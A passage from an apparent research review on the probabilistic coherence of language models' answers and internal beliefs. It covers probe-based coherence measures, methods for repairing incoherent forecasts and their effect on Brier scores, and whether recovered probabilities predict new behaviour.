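Across the 15 models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91), although their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The correlation may partly reflect memory, because some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, and a model that remembers an outcome will be both coherent and right.

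Adding questions can never reduce the distance. A single answer is always coherent, so a small distance means little unless the questions constrain one another. When Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed but chose ones with tighter logical links, the distance increased.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured the distance from coherence using models' internal states instead of their stated answers. They trained probes on the internal states of 12 models to estimate whether a statement was true, false or neither, and applied them to pairs of statements and to conditionals of the form "Given x, P". At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, but most were close. Making them coherent typically required changing each probability by 1.5 percentage points for statements about which country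 a city is in, 5.2 for medical uses of drugs and 6.2 for definitions of words. Some of this closeness may come from training the probes on consistent labels.

### Repairing forecasts

Forecasting is a good place to test repairs, because the outcomes eventually show whether they helped. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote related questions about future events and checked the answers of models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini against ten rules of probability. Models that broke the rules less often were generally better forecasters. Potash's data showed a similar pattern, with large residuals tending to come with inaccurate answers. The strength of the link depended on the rule. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 for the rule P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B), but only 0.14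 for the limits on the probability of "A or B".

They also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to make them coherent. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, and asks GPT-4o-mini both. It then uses the logarithmic score to make the two answers coherent and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rule used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

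That is consistent with the accuracy theorem, because the theorem covers both answers together and the forecaster returns only one. The gain is also small. If the probabilities given to an event and its negation add up to 1.1, the squared-error repair lowers the average squared error per answer by 0.0025, which is hard to detect when outcomes are so uncertain.

Yuan and colleagues found a larger benefit with a newer system. They gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and had it answer questions from the benchmark ForecastBench and related questions written by another model. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score and the violations of the rule that the probabilities of all alternatives must add to 1.

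| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Model asked to reconcile the forecasts, without training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

If noise were the only cause of the incoherence, averaging ten independent runs would cut the squared violations by 90%. A cut of 42% suggests that noise accounts for a little under half of them and that the rest persists across runs.

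The trained model did best because it read GPT-5.1's written reasoning for each question along with the forecasts, and because its training rewarded it for matching past outcomes as well as for consistency. Without the written reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from using the nearest coherent set. Incoherence shows only that at least one forecast is wrong, and the reasoning helps to identify which one.

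Some systems combine the answers of several specialist models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) points out that each specialist can be coherent while the combination isn't, so checking the specialists separately misses the problem. It proposes measuring the combined answer's distance from the coherent set while the system runs, and moving the answer into that set.

Coherent forecasts can also be absurd. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives the example of an agent that estimates an 8% chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance of it invading Austria. These forecasts are consistent with probability theory, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is an 88% chance it will be Austria. FutureSearch would raise the first number a little and lower the second a lot, which requires knowledge of Europe as well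 as probability theory.

### Does the recovered number predict anything new?

A repaired set of answers can be useful even if nobody ever held it as a belief. Before we could conclude that someone did hold it, it would at least have to pass the new-prediction test.

If the man's latent probabilities are those in the table's second column and he follows the Bayesian sampler, he should say on average that a rainy day has a 70% chance of being cold. The nearest coherent set implies 0.29/0.42, or 69%, so this question couldn't distinguish the two. It would be better to ask how likely a day is to be neither rainy nor cold. The nearest coherent set predicts 37%, while the latent probabilities and his readout together predict 42%.

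Paleka and colleagues came close to running such a test when they checked whether repairing answers with one rule made the forecaster obey the others. If the repair had moved the answers toward coherent beliefs that the model already held, violations of the other rules should have fallen too, but they didn't reliably fall. However, the researchers tried only a few repairs with one small model, and combining two or three noisy answers may not remove enough noise to reveal an underlying belief.

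The embedding method also has little evidence to support it here. Gemma's recovered probabilities correlated at 0.90 with its stated answers and predicted the true probabilities no better than those answers did. The researchers didn't test whether the recovered probabilities predict bets or conditional probabilities. Smolin and Wilder predicted models' decisions from inferred beliefs, but they inferred each belief separately, so their success doesn't depend on the beliefs being coherent.

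Other internal measurements have predicted something new. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes estimating the spread of a model's answer distribution from its internal states, then using that spread to decide how to handle each question. The model generated 30% to 47% less text this way, and its answers were no less accurate.

Dies and colleagues used their probes to estimate each belief's stability, which is how often its probability stays above a threshold when the model assumes other statements that it doesn't reject. They paired beliefs that had the same probability but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, although the confidence interval was clearly above zero in only 11. This is evidence that relations between a model's beliefs affect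 its behavior. But the researchers calculated stability from the probes' original estimates, not from the nearest coherent set, so the result doesn't show that coherent estimates predict behavior better than incoherent ones.
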